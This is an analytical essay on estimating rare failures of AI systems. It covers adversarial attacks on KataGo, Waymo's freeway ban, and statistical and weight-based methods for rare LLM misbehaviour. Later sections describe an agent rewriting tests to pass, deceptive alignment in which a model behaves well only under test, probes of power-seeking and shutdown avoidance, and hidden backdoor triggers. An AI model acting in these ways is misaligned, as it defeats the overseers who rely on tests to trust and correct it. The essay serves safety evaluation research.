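Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

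The attacker loses to amateurs, although its score against KataGo would put it more than 600 Elo points above KataGo.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Using that estimate as a forecast would give a log loss of more than 4.6 nats for each of these games.

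The attacker learned to do this by predicting KataGo from its mechanism. A program trained by self-play normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. Wang and colleagues had the attacker use KataGo's network instead, so it could plan for the moves KataGo would make rather than for good moves. They could run the network on any position but had no direct access to its weights.

Some evidence also suggests that KataGo's internals contain a sign of the problem. Researchers compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. The researchers already knew about the weakness when they found this, so it doesn't show that anyone could have discovered it by studying the activations.

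One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional given that head start would normally be almost certain to beat any opponent.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. In an online comment, Wang points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the top 250, whereas this attacker loses to a weak amateur.

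### Attempts to fix KataGo

Before finding the ring strategy, Wang and colleagues trained their first attacker, which got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. After they added a rule to KataGo against such passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it learned the ring strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more defences:

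- KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.
- They trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, which might have been missing the rings because it mainly processes nearby stones together.

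The first two defences worked well against the attackers that KataGo had trained to resist. Tseng and colleagues then trained or adapted attackers to target each defended program. The table shows how often these attackers won when the defended program used 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
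| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used a version of the ring strategy. Human players found the differences between the versions subtle and all of the versions about equally easy to defend against, but a defence that KataGo had learned against one version often failed against the next.

Another attacker found a different weakness. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which revived a group of the attacker's stones that had looked captured. The attacker was trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo. It won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

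The vision transformer result suggests that the type of network isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never explore positions that both copies misjudge.

Combining transformer layers with the kind KataGo uses may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested such a network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They played it against Wang and colleagues' attacker, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70% of games against an ordinary network and 24% against the mixed one. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against their network, and earlier defences also looked good until someone trained new attackers against them.

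The same pattern is common outside games. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* describes a cycle in which researchers defend machine-learning models against particular attacks, and others then find new attacks that get past the defences.

### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Rare failures can matter even when nobody is looking for them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). California nevertheless banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026.

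On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction closure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

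Waymo had already tried to fix this. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The department pointed out that the November incidents happened after those corrections (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

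A danger like this barely changes an average crash rate. Suppose human drivers had one injury crash per million miles and Waymo's cars had 0.18, which is 82% fewer. Suppose the cars also entered a closed work zone once every five million miles and injured someone in 1% of those cases. Their injury crash rate would rise only to 0.182, which is still 81.8% below the human rate.

The ban is consistent with the crash figures. It doesn't show that Waymo's cars enter work zones more often than human drivers do, since that would require knowing how often humans make the same mistake. But a forecaster who relied on the cars' goal of driving safely and legally would have been right about nearly every trip and wrong about the work-zone incidents. The May incidents would have been a better guide to the November ones than that goal.

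Freeways also pose different problems from city streets. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calls freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", and another Waymo manager notes that collisions are more severe at higher speeds.

### Whether rare failures shrink as average skill grows

An optimist could argue that better average performance will fix rare failures too, because average regret limits the share of disasters just as it limits the share of wrong actions. If a system's average regret is r and every disaster has a regret of at least L, the chance of a disaster is at most r/L, so halving the average regret halves this limit.

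Waymo's record partly supports the optimist. In November 2025 the company reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. If that figure is comparable with the 95% from 2026, Waymo's serious-injury crash rate fell from 9% of the human rate to 5%. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

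In poker, exploitability fell by a factor of more than 200 from Polaris to Cepheus. More search also makes KataGo harder to beat. The original attacker's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 simulations per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so search alone isn't a practical solution.

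Search helped more after KataGo had trained on ring positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence. The attacker won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully resistant if it trained against enough different attacks.

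But the limit of r/L applies only while dangerous situations come up as often as they did when the average regret was measured. An opponent can make them much more common. Ring-shaped groups are presumably rare in KataGo's ordinary games, but the attacker creates them on purpose in game after game. A new environment can do the same, as when Waymo's cars began using freeways and encountered work zones there.

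Extra training can also replace one weakness with another. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker that beat the latest version of KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an earlier, weaker one. Hyperborean 2009 had better match results than its predecessors but was more exploitable.

I think the optimist is probably right about accidents in familiar conditions, where developers can find failures and train on them. The optimist's case is much weaker when conditions change or someone is looking for ways to make the system fail.

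Even in familiar conditions, a lower failure rate doesn't guarantee fewer failures. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. If a system's failure rate halves while people use it three times as much, the number of failures still rises by half.

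## Estimating the chance of rare, costly behaviour

A test with no failures still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of a test with no failures would have been less than 5%. The table applies this rule to a system that people use a billion times.

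| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To be 95% confident that a deployment of a billion uses will cause no more than one failure on average, testers need three billion trials without a failure, three times as many as the uses in the deployment.

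The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use and testers recognise every failure. If testers miss half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Developers who fix a failure and then repeat the same trials can't apply the rule to the second run, because they changed the system to pass those trials.

OpenAI has made its trials more realistic by having a new model write the next response in conversations that users had with an earlier one (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers tested four GPT-5 models on about 1.3 million conversations, and fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from its real use. But even if one model had handled all 1.3 million conversations without a failure, the rule of three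 would still allow up to 2,300 failures in a billion uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution when events are rare enough.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only whether each answer was acceptable does not show how likely an unacceptable answer was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's response to that query shows a certain behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will usually pass a test that samples one answer, but it is much more dangerous than a query with a probability of one in a billion.

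Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

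The method fits the line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to rarer queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by two-thirds.

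| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.45 | Forecast |

The test probably contained no failures, yet the forecast is that the worst query in a billion will elicit one almost half the time. This extends the line six orders of magnitude beyond the test, while Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three.

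Their main experiments used requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which misses other wordings of the same instructions.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, which fits a line to the highest scores.

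Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### When the extrapolation fails

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also uses only ten scores, so an unusual test set can change the forecast considerably.

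*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic messages from real users and found a more systematic error. The paper measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

They give two reasons a forecast can be too low. The highest scores may follow a curve instead of a straight line, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test lacks. They illustrate the second with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal, using its expected regret on each layout as the risk score. About 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three on average. When the test includes none, the line is fitted only to the easy layouts, so the forecast is too low.

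Forecasters cannot predict an agent's performance on rare inputs from its performance on common ones if the two are barely related. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the agent itself so that a small test would predict its worst results. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 and the agent's worst regret by more than two-thirds, but ordinary training for higher reward improved the forecast about as much. In another experiment, where a language model had to keep a password secret, their method cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, while training that only made leaks less likely cut it by a factor of less than 6.

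### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Someone with a model's weights can estimate rare failures more cheaply through *importance sampling*, which means drawing samples from a source where failures are common and then correcting for the difference. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain query once in 10,000 attempts, and a modified version is 2,000 times as likely to give each of those harmful answers. Of 500 answers from the modified version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as only 1/2,000 of an answer, so the estimate is

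100 / (2,000 × 500) = 0.0001

A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would probably have seen no failures, and could then have ruled out only failure rates above 6 in 1,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates the modified version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations, which makes the model less likely to refuse. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

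They also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most probable answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

Importance sampling works poorly if the modified version rarely makes some of the original model's mistakes, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the modified version almost never gives, a typical estimate will be half the true rate, and the sample will not reveal the error.

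### Extrapolating from activations

Angell and colleagues studied failures that are rare because a model seldom gives a certain answer to a fixed query. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied failures that are rare because few inputs cause them. They used three small transformers that always output their most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

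They fed the models random inputs of eight types, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and estimated how often the models would output a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured with about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the target token more likely. The other used *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find such inputs. The better version records the model's final activations, which determine its output, and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across runs. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from each of the other runs. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations,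 and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for which nobody can feasibly find a matching input. Anyone who knew what the model computes could still estimate the probability of a given code by treating the codes as random.

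The ranking also depends on how researchers score the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's outputs were first adjusted using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

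Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison with a score that allows estimates of zero and doesn't need this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and methods based on activations scored better. When the score penalised low estimates heavily, Wu and Hilton's activation method did best, because it tends to overestimate.

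When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, a new method by Parulekar and Liu did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It draws these copies from a simplified statistical model of the activations, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the accuracy of that model.

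### Estimating behaviour from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to estimate how networks behave without running them on sample inputs, which its researchers call *mechanistic estimation*. The center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential advantage with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once. If each condition has a one-in-a-million chance, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate that probability, but someone who knew that the catastrophe required these three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million trials in total.

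The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If the third always holds when the first two do, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate.

In May 2026, the organisation published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which gives a method that beats sampling for simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method starts with the known averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. For more accuracy, it also tracks more complicated relationships among groups of three or four units.

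They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In networks 256 units wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

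The method's advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Their method's typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

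These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because its code is unoptimised.

A more serious limitation is that the method works only for random networks, which don't do anything useful. Training creates particular relationships among many units at once. The method ignores most of these, but a trained model's dangerous behaviour might depend on them. The organisation's researchers hope to record these relationships during training, but in 2025 they reported only partial progress, on networks with two layers of weights where training had changed only the second. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the messages people send to a chatbot.

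If researchers solve these problems, developers could use the estimates in training as well as testing. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. Ordinary training can't respond to a danger that never comes up in the training examples, but an estimate calculated from the weights could include it.

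### Situations where harm would serve the goal

Knowing a system's goal helps predict a rare failure when the harmful action would serve that goal. For example, an agent whose goal is to make its program pass a set of tests could benefit from rewriting the tests, but only if it has permission to edit them and can't easily fix the program. A forecaster can identify these situations before the agent has done anything wrong.

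This can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose the agent has such an opportunity once in ten million tasks. A random test of 100,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of including one. If testers instead construct 300 such opportunities and the agent never rewrites the tests, the 3/n rule puts the chance that it does so at no more than 1% per opportunity. The overall rate of this failure is then at most

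0.01 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 in a billion

Reaching the same limit with random tasks would take three billion trials. The calculation covers only this one failure, and it requires knowing how often the opportunity arises. If a new employer gives the agent permission to edit tests a thousand times as often, the limit also rises a thousandfold.

The agent must also treat the constructed situations as real. Wu and Hilton discuss *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when it thinks it is. Tests that find no bad behaviour are then very weak evidence that the model will behave well outside training, however many there are. The model's goal gives testers a reason to worry, but they can't tell from the goal which clues the model uses.

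Jones and colleagues combined extrapolation with situations of this kind. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer would give the model more power, keep it from being shut down or move its weights elsewhere, and varied the instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its role, such as assisting with sales or medical work. In the tests where no instructions had raised the probability of the harmful answer above 50%, their forecast of the highest probability in a larger set of instructions was off by 14 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in a more open-ended setting.

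### Slips and misread inputs

Knowing a system's goal helps little in predicting failures that don't serve that goal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, and found that this could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, they estimated that rewording raised Phi-4's chance of complying from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first probability is too low to check by direct sampling, but the second is high enough. A forecaster who assumed the model's goal was to refuse harmful requests would have expected it to refuse both versions.

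Misread inputs are slightly different. Suppose a medical system reads a dose of 1.0 milligrams as 10 and then recommends the best treatment for a patient who has taken 10. The system's goal explains the recommendation only to someone who knows about the misreading. To estimate how often such misreadings happen, a forecaster has to test the system on many prescriptions or study how it reads them.

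Some mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, which raises a model's error-incoherence. Testers can find these by sampling enough answers to the same query, but they will find a mistake that the system always makes on one rare input only if they try that input.

### Matching the method to the failure

The best method depends on what makes a failure rare.

| Kind of failure | Most useful method | Main weakness |
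| --- | --- | --- |
| Random slips on ordinary inputs | Repeated trials, or importance sampling with access to the weights | The modified model may not make the same slips |
| Failures that become gradually more likely across similar inputs | Extrapolation from the highest elicitation probabilities | Deployment may include a kind of input missing from the test |
| Misread inputs | Trials with altered inputs, with activations as a further check | Testers may not think of the alteration that matters |
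| Harmful actions that serve the goal | Trials in situations where the action would pay | Testers may have the wrong goal, or the system may recognise the test |
| Weaknesses that an opponent looks for | Training an attacker, as researchers did for Go and poker | A failed search doesn't show that the system is safe |
| Hidden triggers | Analysis of the weights | No method can yet do this reliably for large trained networks |

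For the first two kinds, developers can already make useful estimates, though the extrapolations need a wide margin for error. For harmful actions that serve the goal, it makes sense to choose test situations based on the goal, then run trials to measure what the system does in them. The goal alone doesn't give a failure rate, and random trials would hardly ever include the situations where a harmful action serves the goal.

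Hidden triggers are the hardest case. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message contains a certain sequence of 12 letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such sequences, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. Extrapolation would also fail if the model showed no sign of the behaviour without the full sequence, and developers couldn't infer the letters from the model's apparent goal. Even if they correctly estimated that random text almost never contains the sequence, this would offer little protection, because anyone who knew the sequence could cause the failure at will. Developers would have to find the trigger in the weights and remove it.
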